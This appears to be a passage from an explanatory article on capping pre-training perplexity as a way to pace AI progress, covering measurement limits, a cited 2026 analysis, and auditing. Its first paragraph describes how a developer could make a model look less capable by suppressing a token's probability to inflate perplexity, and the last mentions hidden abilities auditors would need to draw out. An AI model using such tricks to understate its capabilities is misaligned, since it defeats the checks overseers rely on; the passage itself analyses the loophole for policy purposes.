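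A company could also make a model look less capable than it is by raising its perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could still be very capable. A smaller change would be harder to spot. If a company trained its model to cut the probability of one token in a hundred by a factor of 22,000, the loss would rise by 0.1 and a perplexity of 10 would become about 11.

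Even an honestly measured perplexity would need converting into something people care about. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The difficulties Pachocki himself listed include that perplexity is detached from practical tests and that nobody knows how low it can go. A guard band can allow for errors in measuring perplexity, but it can't show at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous.

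Larsen and colleagues want AI progress to slow now for several reasons, so they think they don't need to know exactly which perplexity is dangerous. They support the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits, but warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods and could catch up quickly once someone loosened or broke a limit. Slowing progress is a sensible use for perplexity, but staying within the limit doesn't show that a model is safe, because its later training could still make it dangerous.

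Their support also depends on a reasonable third party judging whether companies comply. Auditors might have to read a company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Anthropic let METR study a good deal of sensitive material about its training but kept most of the best evidence out of the published report. Auditors of a perplexity limit could face the same restriction.
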